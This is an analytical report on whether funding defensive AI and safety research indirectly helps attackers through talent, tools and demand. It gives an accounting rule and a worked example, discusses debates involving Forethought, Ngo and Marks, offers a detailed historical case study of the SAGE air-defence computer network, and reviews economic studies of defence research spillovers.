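# Does funding defensive AI also advance offence? Talent, tools and demand as indirect routes

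## What an indirect spillover is and how to measure one

Defensive AI is artificial intelligence built to protect people or systems from harm. It includes software that looks for security flaws before intruders find them, models that help detect or treat dangerous infections, and research on AI safety, which tries to keep AI systems doing what their developers and users intend. Governments, charities and companies fund this work, and some of their money may end up helping attackers. The best-known route is direct dual use, in which someone uses a defensive product to attack a victim. For example, a thief could search for flaws in a hospital's network with the same program the hospital uses to find them.

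An indirect spillover occurs when attackers become able to do more through one of a defensive project's by-products: the people it trains, the data and software it leaves behind, or the things it buys. This can happen even if the product itself stays on a locked server or never works. A rough way to tell indirect spillovers from direct ones is to suppose that the product vanished on the day the team finished it, but the staff, files and purchases remained. Any gain to attackers that would still occur is indirect.

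The line between direct dual use and indirect spillover is sometimes unclear. Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024), in *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, classify a system as offensive or defensive by what people design it for or use it for, so one model can be both. They also highlight adaptability, which is how easily someone can modify a system or transfer what it has learned to a new one. An intruder who retrains a published defensive model to write attacks is still using the product, so that is direct dual use. The spillover is indirect if a company uses the model's dataset to train something else.

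### People, tools and money

In the talent channel, people gain training or prominence through defensive funding and later work on general or offensive capability. For example, a doctoral student funded by a cyber-defence grant might learn to train large models, then join the coding team of a frontier lab, a company that trains the most capable general AI models.

Spillover through the tooling channel happens when others build different systems using the datasets, software, methods and tests that a project produced for defence. For example, a team might write a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks for scoring AI systems) to measure how well its tool repairs security flaws, and a lab might then train its next general model on the same tasks.

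Through the demand channel, defenders' spending, or the prospect of it, helps to finance general models or steers their development. For example, a group of banks pays for a general model to check the banks' code, and the revenue helps the lab to train a larger model.

In *AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025), Lizka Vaintrob and Owen Cotton-Barratt of Forethought, a research organisation that studies the consequences of advanced AI, recommend speeding up protective applications by curating data for them, writing ways to score them, steering computing power towards them, moving people into them and raising demand. They observe that benchmarks speed up the development of whatever does well on them, because they permit automated learning and give developers a target. That mechanism isn't specific to defence. The methods that speed up a protective tool are largely the same channels through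 which its benefits spill over to offence.

### From the project to the attacker

Arguments about spillovers often treat two steps as one. The first step is that a defensive project raises general capability, meaning what a model can do across many tasks, which attackers and defenders can both use. The second is that this rise in general capability raises offensive capability, meaning what an attacker can do with the systems available. Evidence that a safety grant helped a lab build a better model establishes only the first step.

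The second step depends heavily on the field. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026), a paper on tracking how far AI takes over AI research, gives the standard example of systems that find software vulnerabilities, which could strengthen both cyber defence and cyber attack. Corsi and colleagues think that attackers often start with an advantage, since exploiting one existing weakness takes less coordination than defending everything. The attacker's advantage looks larger in biology. Moulange, in *Defensive acceleration needs execution, not just good intentions*, summarises a RAND study that found five asymmetries between attack and defence, four of them in the attacker's favour. Pathogens copy themselves, while vaccines need factories. A vial of pathogen costs less than billions of vaccine doses. Attackers can choose among more than 1,500 known pathogens that infect humans, and they can keep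 trying after a failure. The fifth asymmetry favours defenders, who have better access to knowledge and materials and can mostly work in the open. On that account, a model that helped vaccine designers and weapon designers equally would still leave the public worse protected.

Access also matters, because a capability that a lab keeps behind strict controls helps attackers less than one anyone can download, even if the same defensive project contributed to both.

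The order in which capabilities arrive also matters. Forethought argues that even a small speed-up could matter if it made a protective capability arrive before the dangerous one it counters. A spillover that sped up both by the same number of months would not change their order, but it would still do some harm, for example by giving hospitals fewer months to install a patch. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* points out that human and institutional responses may not speed up along with the technology.

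### Defensive acceleration

The case for funding defensive projects is usually called defensive acceleration, or def/acc. It means deliberately using advanced AI to improve safety and security, so that protection gets ahead of the threat. It is part of a broader idea called differential technological development, or trying to influence the order in which technologies arrive so that protective ones come first. Its supporters see a practical advantage over trying to hold dangerous work back. Forethought's *Appendices to AI Tools for Existential Security* (2025) notes that a group can speed something up on its own, whereas slowing something down generally needs wide agreement, and that a competitor may step in where one developer stops.

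Moulange breaks defensive acceleration into three steps: choose a strategically important field and find technologies in it that favour defence; develop those first, faster or further than the others; and get them to defenders and make sure they help. To choose technologies, he borrows two questions from Jason Matheny, the head of RAND, about how long a major rival state and a well-funded terrorist group would each need to turn a technology into a weapon after learning of it. By that standard, he rates protein design as neutral, because it is about equally useful for making vaccines and pathogens. He rates tools that trace an engineered pathogen to its laboratory of origin as clearly defensive, with no offensive advantage.

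Matheny's questions are about products. Building a tracing tool that is useless to a terrorist can still teach twenty people how to train large models on genetic sequences. Assessing indirect spillovers would also require asking where the staff are likely to go next and who else will want the data.

The last of Moulange's steps, execution, matters here because a defensive tool that nobody adopts gives no protection but can still produce its full spillover. He complains that many academic tools never reach the defenders their authors mention, because nobody asked whether vaccine developers wanted them and the published code is hard to run. The authors have still learned just as much from building such a tool, and its dataset is just as public.

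### The accounting rule

To estimate the spillover of a project, take each channel in turn. Multiply the size of the flow by its relevance to offence, and multiply the result by the share of the flow that would not have happened anyway. Add up the channels and subtract displacement. In symbols:

S = (F₁ × R₁ × A₁) + (F₂ × R₂ × A₂) + (F₃ × R₃ × A₃) − D

The subscripts stand for talent, tooling and demand. F is the size of the flow, in a suitable unit such as engineer-years, reuses of a dataset or dollars of revenue. R is the gain for attackers per unit of flow. It combines the two steps described above by multiplying how much a unit of flow raises general capability by how much general capability raises offensive capability. If either factor is near zero, the spillover is too.

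Estimating A requires a counterfactual, an account of what would have happened without the defensive project. If a lab would have hired the same person anyway, or written an equally good benchmark the same month, then A is zero for that flow, even if the flow is large. D is displacement, the loss to other work when the project takes people, computing power or money that this work would have used. D includes only lost work that would have helped attackers, measured in the same unit as the other terms. A cyber-defence team displaces a good deal of such work if it hires engineers away from a frontier lab, but almost none if it hires them from a supermarket chain.

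S measures only the gain to attackers. A project with a positive S may still be worth funding, because its product protects people and the same rise in general capability helps defenders. Those benefits need to be estimated separately.

### A worked example

In this invented example, a grant employs 20 engineers on a defensive project for three years. Without it, 8 of them would have worked at frontier labs throughout, and the other 12 would have had jobs unrelated to AI. When the grant ends, 12 of the 20 go to frontier labs, because the project taught them to do AI work and made some of them known in the field.

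During the grant the labs go without 8 engineers for three years, a displacement of 24 engineer-years. Afterwards they have 12 of these people where they would have had 8, which is a gain of 4 engineer-years every year. After n further years the balance is 4n − 24. It reaches zero after six further years, nine years after the grant began, and only then does the sign turn. Someone who checked two years after the money ran out would find the labs 16 engineer-years down and might reasonably call the grant a brake on AI progress. (In the terms of the rule, F is 12n, A is one third because 4 of the 12 are additional, and R multiplies the gain and the loss alike, so it affects the size of the answer and not its sign.)

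Now suppose the grant also raises the engineers' productivity by a proportion p. The yearly gain becomes 12 × (1 + p) − 8.

| Years after the grant ends | No change in productivity | 25% more productive | 50% more productive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −24 | −24 | −24 |
| 2 | −16 | −10 | −4 |
| 4 | −8 | +4 | +16 |
| 6 | 0 | +18 | +36 |
| 10 | +16 | +46 | +76 |

*Balance for the frontier labs, in engineer-years of ordinary productivity.*

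If the engineers become 25% more productive, the labs recover their loss after about three years and five months. If they become 50% more productive, it takes less than two and a half years. Even if the grant sent nobody extra to the labs, and the original 8 were 25% more productive, the labs would recover their loss after twelve years. But the grant could also make the engineers less productive, because 8 of them would otherwise have spent the three years inside a lab, probably learning a lot. If all 12 ended up a third less productive than they would have been without the grant, the yearly gain would be zero and the labs would never recover their loss.

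Relevance can matter even more than productivity if it differs between the old job and the new one. Suppose one twentieth of an ordinary lab engineer's work bears on offence, but people leaving a cyber-defence project join teams where one fifth does. The displacement is then 24 × 0.05 = 1.2 offence-relevant engineer-years, and the yearly gain is (12 × 0.2) − (8 × 0.05) = 2.0. At ordinary productivity, the total gain exceeds the displacement after about seven months.

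Two of the example's simplifications are questionable. The first is that all 12 engineers stay at the labs indefinitely. If the yearly gain of 4 engineer-years shrank by 20% a year as people moved on, it would total no more than 20, and the loss of 24 would never be recovered. The second is that labs do not replace the people they miss. If they filled half of the empty posts with equally good recruits, the loss would be only 12 engineer-years. But half of the later arrivals would then also take posts that somebody else would have filled, which would halve the gain and leave the turning point unchanged. Estimates should therefore count replacement in both the loss and the gain. The number of equally good recruits depends on how quickly the supply of researchers responds to money, and economists have measured how much research funding goes into higher pay rather than more researchers.

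### How large the effect might be

In March 2025, in the first of Forethought's appendices, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt asked whether speeding up a beneficial application might bring forward transformative AI (AI powerful enough to remake society) and so leave less time to prepare for it. Their answer depends on how close the application is to the core of AI progress.

They give an automated negotiation tool as an example of a peripheral application. Work on such a tool can affect the pace of AI only by adding to general excitement and investment, which speeds AI up, or by drawing talented people away from other areas of AI, which slows it down. They expect the net effect to be very small, so the direct benefits of a well-chosen application will very likely outweigh it. Other applications, if they succeed, may spill over substantially, as when automating research in one field helps to automate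 it in another. For these, they would weigh the benefit of having the application earlier against how much better prepared the world would be if AI as a whole came later. They add that, however much someone dislikes faster AI, such an application will probably still be worth building in some circumstances.

The distinction is useful, but "very small" comes without an estimate, and the appendix considers only the talent a project takes away. That covers the first three years of the worked example but omits the engineers' later careers, which reverse the sign of the effect. It is also not obvious that the projects attracting the most defensive money are peripheral. Negotiation software may be, but finding flaws in a large body of code uses the same programming skill that labs want for everything else, and automated safety research, one of Forethought's listed priorities, is very close to automated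 AI research.

In a second appendix, Forethought warns that a funder's push may have no lasting counterfactual effect, because the market would have built the application anyway or because later models make the work trivial to repeat. According to the main paper, there might be room to speed up the most obviously profitable applications by only weeks or a few months, and neglected ones by perhaps years. This reduces both the benefit of a defensive project and its spillover. It also means that A shrinks with time, since a dataset that was two years ahead of the market counts for only two years. To make the effect last, Forethought suggests investing in good datasets rather than add-on software fitted to one model. Datasets remain useful when the model changes, but unfortunately this also makes them worth reusing for other purposes.

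Other writers think the spillover from safety work has been large. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, argues that much well-intended work on alignment, the part of AI safety that tries to make systems pursue the goals people intend, speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. The fullest statement of the case is Richard Ngo's *What just happened?* (2026). Ngo, who worked at DeepMind and then at OpenAI, holds that alignment researchers at those two companies and at Anthropic played a major role in advancing the frontier over the past decade.

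Part of Ngo's evidence concerns ChatGPT, whose effect on investment is disputed, and much of the rest concerns people. Geoffrey Irving, a safety researcher, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind, where the leadership had paid relatively little attention to large language models. According to Sebastian Mallaby's book *The Infinity Machine*, which Ngo quotes, Irving's arrival was the deciding factor in changing this, and in 2020 he and a colleague began work on DeepMind's first large language model. At OpenAI, Dario Amodei led the effort to train GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips. One of his arguments was that better safety research needed stronger models. These are strong examples of influence but weaker examples of spillover in the strict sense, because Amodei and Irving were building more capable models on purpose. A safety funder's responsibility for that depends on whether its money put them in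 a position to do it.

Ngo's more general point, about the counterfactual, is a problem for anyone who uses the accounting rule. People at each company told themselves that if they held back, someone else would do the work anyway. But he says that "someone else" was most likely another group of researchers who also worked in the name of safety and excused themselves in the same way. Suppose that three labs could each make an advance within a month of the others. Each sets its own A close to zero, and each is right when considered alone. But if all three had abstained, the advance might have come years later. Anyone who estimates the share that would have happened anyway therefore has to state whether the estimate is for one grant, one funder, or everybody who accepts the same argument.

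Sam Marks, who leads work at Anthropic on supervising AI systems that are hard for people to check, replied under Ngo's post. He granted many of the examples and thought it basically inevitable that progress on alignment makes AI easier to sell and so attracts money, because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. But he called this "far from decisive" without a careful look at the good the same work had done, and added that developers still compete mainly on intelligence. Marks acknowledged that he has an interest in the answer. Ngo has a different kind of interest because he has publicly broken with the field, and he relies in places on memory and private conversations. Ngo answered that nobody can reliably evaluate the counterfactuals Marks's assessment would require, and he does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. A third participant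 asked for "numbers instead of just vibes" in a proper accounting of the downsides.

Jan Kulveit, a member of an alignment research group in Prague, described one obstacle to such an accounting in the same discussion. At a retreat in early 2023, his group talked about giving language models space to reason before answering, and about software that would let them carry out longer tasks. These looked like easy ways to make models more capable, so the group published nothing about them and worked on other things. He says it received almost no credit for that, and for some years had trouble finding money and keeping people. A count based on papers, code and job moves misses ideas that people kept quiet, so it will tend to make the spillover from safety money look larger than it was. It is hard to say how much larger, since anyone can claim to have held something back.

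## How the SAGE air-defence system built up the computer industry

Kulveit's obstacle is smaller for SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, because the project ended decades ago and left behind payrolls, patent licences and sales figures. SAGE was the computer network that the US Air Force bought in the 1950s to help stop Soviet bombers. It was not AI in the modern sense, but it supplied people, tools and money to the young computer industry, and some of these later served offence.

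The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. The next year a committee under George Valley, a physicist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), proposed dividing the United States into sectors, each with a control centre. Radar stations would send digitised readings by telephone line to the centre, where a computer would combine them into a track for every aircraft in the sector. Once the system was running, the crew compared the tracks with filed flight plans. If an aircraft had no flight plan, an operator pointed a light gun at its blip on the screen. The computer then showed the aircraft's height, speed and direction, worked out where a fighter or missile could intercept it, and helped to steer one there.

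MIT's Lincoln Laboratory designed SAGE and IBM built the computers. Each weighed at least 250 tons, and most centres had two, so that one could take over if the other failed. The first centre opened in New Jersey in mid-1958, and by 1963 the network covered 23 sectors.

IBM's own history of the project puts the cost of SAGE at about $8 billion, the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) puts it at $8 billion to $12 billion, and the Computer History Museum's *How Big Was SAGE?* puts it at more than $10 billion, or over $70 billion in 2000 dollars. The estimates may differ because they include different things, since the network needed radars, buildings and telephone lines as well as computers.

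The public got little protection for that money. Rozee (2015), in *The Air Force Goes Digital*, a history thesis, argues that enemy bombers could easily have jammed the radars. The National Research Council calls SAGE a technical success but says it was out of date by the time it was finished, because the main threat had moved from bombers to missiles. SAGE is therefore an extreme example of a defensive project whose spillover didn't depend on how well the system protected anyone.

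### A university for programmers

Hardly anyone in 1955 knew how to write a large program, and the obvious candidates, IBM and the telephone company AT&T, declined to write SAGE's. O'Reilly's *Software*, a chapter from a book on the SAGE computer, quotes a participant who remembered IBM's reply as "No, we sell equipment." The RAND Corporation, a research institute that worked for the Air Force, accepted the job. Its programming and training division soon outgrew the rest of RAND, and RAND turned it into a separate nonprofit company, the System Development Corporation (SDC).

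The fullest account of what SDC did is *The System Builders* (1981) by Baum, a long-serving employee. SDC advertised across the country for people with a background in mathematics or science and gave them psychological tests. Recruiters then explained the job to those who passed, because few of them knew what a programmer was. Trainees started on about $350 a month. They took an eight-week course on the IBM machine and, from 1957, another eight weeks on the SAGE programs. People without degrees did as well in training as people with them. Jacobs, a manager at Lincoln, recalls in the memoir *The SAGE Air Defense System* (1986) that the laboratory could not find enough of the engineers it wanted, and was surprised by how many recruits from music and psychology became competent programmers.

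SAGE added greatly to the world's supply of programmer training. According to Baum, all the computer manufacturers together provided 2,500 student-weeks of instruction in July 1954, and three years later SDC gave its own staff more than 10,000. IBM's course for the project also trained people from Lincoln, RAND, the Air Force, Bell, Western Electric and IBM itself, so several employers had these skills from the start.

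The share of the world's programmers who worked on SAGE is uncertain. Rozee, citing the historian Paul Edwards, puts it at one in eight for the mid-1950s. Dr. Dobb's *History of Computing #1* gives 20% for 1953, two years before RAND's first programmers arrived at Lincoln. Baum's figures allow a rough check. An industry directory listed 1,200 programmers in the United States in 1955. At the end of that year RAND had 75 people working on SAGE at Lincoln, and Jacobs's memoir puts the laboratory's own programming group at fewer than 100. That makes at most 175, or about 15% of the American total and somewhat less of the world's. One in eight is therefore believable for 1955. The 1953 date for the 20% figure looks too early, but the figure might fit a later year, since SDC alone had 700 programmers by 1958.

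Both figures depend on who counts as a programmer. Experts Baum consulted thought only about 200 of the 1,200 were properly experienced. Melvin Kappler, who became SDC's first president, said that in 1955 RAND had employed about 25 talented programmers, over a tenth of the country's total.

SDC did little to keep the people it trained. Air Force salary guidelines limited raises, and after two years an ambitious programmer could double his pay at a defence contractor such as Northrop or Litton. Kappler regarded SDC as a "university for programmers", so the company did not oppose recruiters or match their offers. By 1958 about 20% of its programmers were leaving each year. On average, half the trainees had left after four years and 70% after seven.

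Baum reports that 6,000 former SDC employees were "feeding the industry" by 1963. The National Research Council describes them as 6,000 people trained in computer systems who had moved to other businesses. But Baum's number appears to cover everyone who had left, including psychologists, secretaries and clerks. If SDC had about 800 programmers and lost a fifth of them each year, about 160 left each year, or roughly a thousand between 1957 and 1963. That is still a lot for a profession that had numbered 1,200 in 1955, though some later returned to SDC.

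### From radar tracks to airline seats

Magnetic-core memory was the most valuable hardware to come out of the project. Jay Forrester's group at MIT was building a computer called Whirlwind, which the US Navy had first wanted for a flight simulator. Whirlwind had to respond to events as they happened, but the electrostatic tubes that stored its data were expensive, small in capacity and unreliable.

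Core memory holds each bit in a tiny magnetic ring, magnetised one way for a 1 and the other way for a 0. The rings sit in a grid with a wire along every row and every column. To select a ring, the computer sends half the current needed to flip it down one row wire and half down one column wire, so only the ring where they cross gets enough. *The memory in every forecast* (2026) explains that this saves drive circuits, because their number grows with the sum of the rows and columns, while the number of rings grows with their product. A 64-by-64 grid holds 4,096 bits and needs 128 drivers. Reading a ring erases it, so the computer writes the value back straight away.

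When Whirlwind received its first bank of core memory in August 1953, IBM had been working with Forrester's group for almost a year, and IBM's engineers were struggling to give their next commercial machine enough memory. In 1954, according to History of Computer Communications' *Real-Time Computing*, IBM announced two commercial computers with core memory, the 704 and the 705, and the 704 made IBM the technological leader. MIT also licensed core memory to IBM's competitors, including Univac, RCA, General Electric and Burroughs, and collected $25 million in royalties on non-government sales. The National Research Council says core was the dominant form of computer memory until 1973.

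SAGE also changed how people used computers. Most machines of the time ran jobs in batches, so users handed in a problem and came back later for the answer. A SAGE computer had to process radar reports as they arrived and keep about a hundred operators' screens up to date. Its engineers therefore developed modems, which let computers exchange data over telephone lines, and programs that shared one machine among many tasks.

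Airlines had a similar problem. Ticket agents in many cities sold seats on the same flights, and two agents could sell the same seat if their records did not match. SABRE, the reservation system that IBM developed with American Airlines, connected agents' terminals by telephone line to a central computer, much as SAGE connected radar stations to a computer that tracked aircraft. An agent could check and change a single shared record while the customer waited. The National Research Council says that SAGE technology "contributed substantially" to SABRE, which IBM was marketing by 1964, but that SABRE drew only in part on military experience. Neither statement shows how much later SABRE would have come without SAGE.

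Under the accounting rule, SABRE is a large flow with almost no relevance to offence. It made computers more useful to businesses, but faster flight booking does not help bomber crews. Much of the other commercial computing that came out of SAGE also had little relevance to offence, except where it funded machines that weapons designers later bought.

Some of the spillover is hard to assign to one channel. Kenneth Olsen helped design modular test equipment at Lincoln, then co-founded the Digital Equipment Corporation in 1957. According to Jacobs, the company's first products were a variation on that equipment. Olsen said that Whirlwind technology was the entire basis of the company. Counting Olsen under talent and his modules under tools would count much of the same gain twice.

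### What IBM earned

IBM says that 80% of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955 came from SAGE. Historians have estimated that Air Force contracts, for SAGE and other work including a contract connected with the B-52 bomber, provided over half of the company's electronic data-processing revenue during the 1950s. The two figures are compatible, because IBM sold few computers between 1952 and 1955 and SAGE's share would have fallen as commercial sales grew. Neither figure includes the punched-card machines that made up most of IBM's business at the start of the decade.

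Rozee's version, that more than half of IBM's income in the 1950s came from military sources, is broader than either and probably too high. History of Computer Communications notes that IBM had about 90% of the punched-card market in 1951, and those machines earned a great deal from civilian customers. However, the National Research Council says that federal contracts paid for more than half of IBM's research and development in the 1950s, and still for about 35% in 1963.

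The total is less certain than the share. The National Research Council says IBM earned over $500 million from 56 computers, or about $9 million each. IBM also counts 56 computers but puts the price at $30 million each, or nearly $1.7 billion in total. The higher price may include installation, maintenance or equipment from other firms, but IBM does not break it down.

The production contract also let IBM expand before its competitors. Thomas Watson Jr., then its president, wanted the contract so badly that he agreed to build a factory on a handshake from Forrester. About 300 people at IBM were working on SAGE full-time at the end of 1953, and more than 7,000 by 1958. History of Computer Communications argues that this experience, together with the technology IBM learned from MIT, put the company ahead in the commercial market. Dr. Dobb's suggests that without the SAGE money IBM might not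 have been able to develop the System/360, its successful computer family of the 1960s. That is possible, but IBM was also investing heavily with its own money. The National Research Council says federally sponsored research was only one element in the success of IBM and other companies.

### What would have happened without SAGE

If IBM had lost the SAGE contract, another firm would have gained much of its advantage. Forrester held serious discussions with Remington Rand, RCA, Raytheon and Sylvania before choosing IBM. Remington Rand already sold the Univac, the first commercial stored-program electronic computer in the United States, and could presumably have used a guaranteed order just as well. So SAGE may account for IBM's lead in the computer industry but not for the industry's existence.

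It is harder to say whether the industry would have grown as fast without SAGE. The Air Force had an alternative in ADIS, a University of Michigan system that updated the existing radar defences with analogue equipment. Rozee shows that many officers preferred ADIS because it fitted the way they already worked, and that MIT won through salesmanship and connections as well as better technology. The Air Force did not decide to phase out the Michigan project until May 1953. If the Air Force had chosen ADIS, the country would still have had an air-defence programme, but one that ordered no giant digital computers and probably trained far fewer programmers.

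IBM would have sold computers without SAGE. In 1951, before it had any SAGE work, it was developing the Defense Calculator with its own money and thought it could find about thirty customers. *Era 1 and Era 2 Breakthroughs and Failures*, a history of early hardware, describes the IBM 650 as the most popular computer of the 1950s. The 650 stored its data on a rotating drum and did not need core memory. Other parts of the government were buying too. The nuclear weapons laboratories gave IBM some assurance that they would take the Defense Calculator, the National Security Agency paid IBM to improve core memory, and the Navy supported a computer company of its own in Minnesota.

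Core memory did not originate in the air-defence programme. An Wang had worked out in 1948 that a computer could read a magnetic core and immediately rewrite it, and Forrester devised his grid in 1949, while the Navy was still paying for Whirlwind. But the Navy planned to cut Whirlwind's budget from $1.15 million to $250,000 in 1951, and the project survived because Valley persuaded the Air Force to take over most of the cost. SAGE therefore deserves credit for finishing core memory and putting it into production early. Many people were working on magnetic storage, so without SAGE, core memory would probably have arrived a few years later rather than not at all.

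Of SAGE's contributions to the computer industry, the supply of programmers probably depended most on the project. IBM and AT&T had both turned the programming work down, and no other employer was training people in such numbers. SDC also recruited mostly from outside the profession, so it took few experienced programmers away from other projects. Businesses would eventually have trained programmers themselves, so SAGE's effect was on the timing and size of the supply. It did not immediately produce a large independent software industry. Campbell-Kelly (1995) puts the combined turnover of all American software firms at still less than half a billion dollars in 1970, so many of the people who left SDC probably wrote programs inside manufacturers, defence contractors and other companies.

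### The route to offence

SAGE began to influence offensive systems before its first centre opened. In March 1958 an officer from the Strategic Air Command, which controlled America's long-range nuclear bombers, visited SDC. According to Kappler, the officer said that General Curtis LeMay had seen SAGE and wanted something like it to show commanders where their forces were. SDC won the software contract in February 1959. By the end of 1960 it had about 550 people working on the new system, SACCS, which displayed the state of the weapons at each base and the position of every bomber.

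Many of the people and methods behind SACCS, Strategic Air Command's control system, came directly from SAGE. The Computer History Museum's *James Wong* lists a mathematician who worked on SAGE from 1955 and led teams on both systems. Jules Schwartz had helped to write SAGE's shared dictionary of data definitions, which let hundreds of programmers write separate parts that worked together. He used this experience to design JOVIAL, a programming language for military control systems that the Air Force and Navy later adopted as a standard. SACCS was larger and more complex than SAGE, but Baum reports that programming it took less than half the labour and money. Defensive work clearly made offensive work cheaper in this case, and the effect took about three years.

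The Strategic Air Command belonged to the same Air Force that had paid for SAGE, and American leaders regarded its bombers as a deterrent, so few of the people involved would have called SACCS a harmful spillover. It still counts as an indirect spillover under the definition used here, because it helped a force whose job was to attack.

SAGE's link to nuclear weapons design is weaker. IBM began building the Stretch supercomputer for the weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in 1956 and delivered it in 1961. Half of the Stretch machines sold went to nuclear weapons research and design. IBM's experience with SAGE must have helped, but weapons scientists had been using electronic computers since 1945, when the first job on the ENIAC, America's first electronic digital computer, was a calculation for the hydrogen bomb. They had money and would have paid for faster machines without SAGE, so SAGE probably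 sped up the development of these computers less than it sped up that of SACCS.

SAGE may also have taken money from offence. Most Air Force generals were former pilots who believed in attacking the enemy's territory, and Rozee says that many of the service's leaders would rather have spent nothing on continental defence. If even a tenth of the lowest cost estimate would otherwise have gone to bombers, SAGE took $800 million from them, more than the $500 million that the National Research Council says IBM earned from the project. In 1952, however, the Secretary of the Air Force promised MIT whatever funding it needed, which suggests that much of the money was not taken from other programmes. It is therefore uncertain whether SAGE increased or reduced American offensive power overall, even though the SACCS spillover is well documented.

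### One dominant buyer and a small funder today

SAGE had so much influence partly because the computer industry was so small. Before 1960, government money accounted for roughly three-quarters of the computer field. SAGE provided most of IBM's computing revenue for a few years, so losing the project in 1954 would have cost IBM most of its computer business. By contrast, a charity that now spent $5 million a year on models from a lab with $10 billion in revenue would provide 0.05% of the lab's income, and losing it as a customer would hardly affect the lab's plans.

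The Air Force was also ordering a machine that did not yet exist. The machine had to run day and night and respond within seconds, and the Air Force paid for the engineering, factories and training this required. A small defensive project today usually rents a model that a lab has already built for other customers, and hires from a pool of engineers whom many companies want, so it bears less responsibility for what the lab does next. A government or a group of large companies that promised to buy a new kind of system in bulk would be closer to the Air Force's position. Historians tend to write about the projects that mattered, so judging how typical SAGE was, even of large defence programmes, requires statistical estimates of research spillovers.

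Small sums can still have large effects when they pay for tools. The Navy spent about $3.6 million on Whirlwind, less than 0.05 per cent of the lowest estimate for SAGE. That money supported the early work on core memory, and Forrester gave part of that work to a graduate student. Core memory spread widely because nearly every computer designer lacked a fast and reliable memory. A modest grant for a dataset or training method that every AI lab lacks could have a similar effect, even if the funder never buys enough to influence a lab's revenue.

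## What economists have measured about defence research, pay and market size

SAGE was a single, unusually large project, but economists have looked for similar effects across many industries, grants and products. Their main difficulty is telling cause from coincidence. Governments and companies both like to fund research in fields that look promising, so public and private spending can rise together even if neither affects the other. The four studies described here try to avoid this problem by examining changes in spending that had little to do with the state of the science, such as those caused by swings in military budgets or an ageing population.

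Several of the results are elasticities, which give the percentage change in one quantity that follows from a 1% change in another. If private research rises by 0.4% when public research rises by 1%, the elasticity is 0.4.

In this literature, "defence research" means any research a defence ministry pays for, including work on bombers and missiles. This is much broader than "defensive work" as this report has used the term so far.

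### Military money and private research

*The Intellectual Spoils of War?* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) examines whether government research funding, and military funding in particular, reduces private research or adds to it. A reduction, which economists call crowding out, can happen because the government pays for work that companies would have done anyway, or hires the people they needed. An increase, called crowding in, can happen if a publicly funded discovery gives companies something worth developing further. The paper compares private research spending with government funding in earlier years, using data on industries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and on individual firms in France.

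To isolate the effect of the funding, they use an instrumental variable, something that changes public funding but should affect private research only through that funding. Their instrument is the military research money that each industry could expect to receive, given changes in defence research spending. When a war raises the military budget, expected funding jumps in aerospace and hardly changes in food processing. The prospects for aerospace research did not cause the war, so if aerospace companies then increase their own research by more than food companies do, the public money is a likely cause.

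The authors find crowding in among the OECD industries and the French firms. In an earlier version of the paper, a 10% increase in government-funded research led to a 4.3% increase in privately funded research, an elasticity of 0.43. The dollar increase depends on how much the government and companies in an industry already spend. If the government spends $100 million and companies spend $200 million, an extra $10 million of public money brings in $8.6 million of private money. If companies spend only $50 million, it brings in about $2.2 million.

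One weakness is that governments which spend more on military research often order more equipment too, so firms may be doing some of the extra private research to prepare for those orders. That would still be a spillover, but it would come through the demand channel.

Research spending is also only an input. In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) studied productivity instead, using every significant postwar change in the research budgets of five US federal agencies. They found that nondefence research raised business productivity in the long run, and the latest version of their paper puts the return at 140% to 210%. According to a summary by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (2024), a Washington think tank, they found no significant effect from defence research and explained this by the long time military inventions often take to reach the public.

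This doesn't contradict Moretti and colleagues' result on private research, because companies can do more research without making the wider economy more productive. But productivity is a poor guide to offence, because an invention kept secret inside an air force may make its bombers more dangerous without raising civilian productivity. SACCS, the bomber control system that grew out of SAGE, would barely have shown up in the productivity figures.

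### Higher pay for the same scientists

Most research spending goes on salaries, and it takes years to train a scientist. In *Does Government R&D Policy Mainly Benefit Scientists and Engineers?*, Goolsbee (1998) argues that the supply of researchers is therefore inelastic: it responds little to higher pay. A government that wants more research has to bid for much the same group of people, so part of its money raises their wages instead of funding more research.

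Goolsbee tested this with wage data from the Current Population Survey, a large survey of American households. Forbes ASAP's *Rerouting the Pork Barrel* (1999), a magazine column about his work, gives the period as 1968 to 1994. He used changes in federal research spending over those years and differences between occupations. Pay rose for aeronautical, mechanical, metallurgical and electrical engineers, who did a lot of defence work. It did not rise in the same way for mining, civil, industrial and chemical engineers, who did little defence work. A general boom in engineering would probably have raised pay in both groups.

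Goolsbee concludes that, because of these higher wages, the usual estimates of how well public research funding works may be 30% to 50% too high. If so, a programme that appears to produce 100 units of extra research would actually produce between 67 and 77. Forbes ASAP claims that most of the money went into salaries, but Goolsbee wrote only "a significant fraction" in his abstract.

The wage evidence comes from few separate episodes, because federal research spending changed direction only a few times between 1968 and 1994. Military build-ups also bring orders for aircraft, which increase demand for aeronautical engineers. Some of the rise in pay may therefore have come from production rather than research funding.

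Higher wages also affect companies that receive no public money. In Goolsbee's example, a computer manufacturer has to pay its electrical engineers more because the government is bidding for people like them, so it can afford less research. This crowding out through wages means a defensive project can displace work at a frontier lab without hiring anyone from the lab.

Who cuts back matters a great deal, though. A lab with billions of dollars from investors can match a higher offer and keep its staff, but a university group or a hospital's security team often can't. If those teams are the ones that lose people, displacement (D) stays small, and the public may even lose one kind of protection to gain another.

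Goolsbee's findings seem to conflict with those of Moretti and colleagues, who reported in the earlier version of their paper that companies had employed more researchers and not just paid them more. Part of the explanation may be that they measured different things. A single industry can grow by hiring from other industries, even when the country has a nearly fixed number of scientists. An aerospace company, for example, could hire researchers away from a car maker.

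How much a defensive project helps offence through talent depends largely on whether it trains new people or competes for existing ones. SAGE added to the supply by training outsiders. A project that hires only experienced AI researchers adds few people at first and mainly raises researchers' pay. It may add more later if the higher pay persuades students to enter the field, a possibility Goolsbee acknowledges, according to Forbes ASAP.

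### Inventions outside the funded firms

In *Estimating Spillovers from Publicly Funded R&D*, Myers and Lanahan (2022) estimate how much invention a research grant causes among people who did not receive it. They study US Department of Energy grants to small firms, which apply with proposals on topics the department announces.

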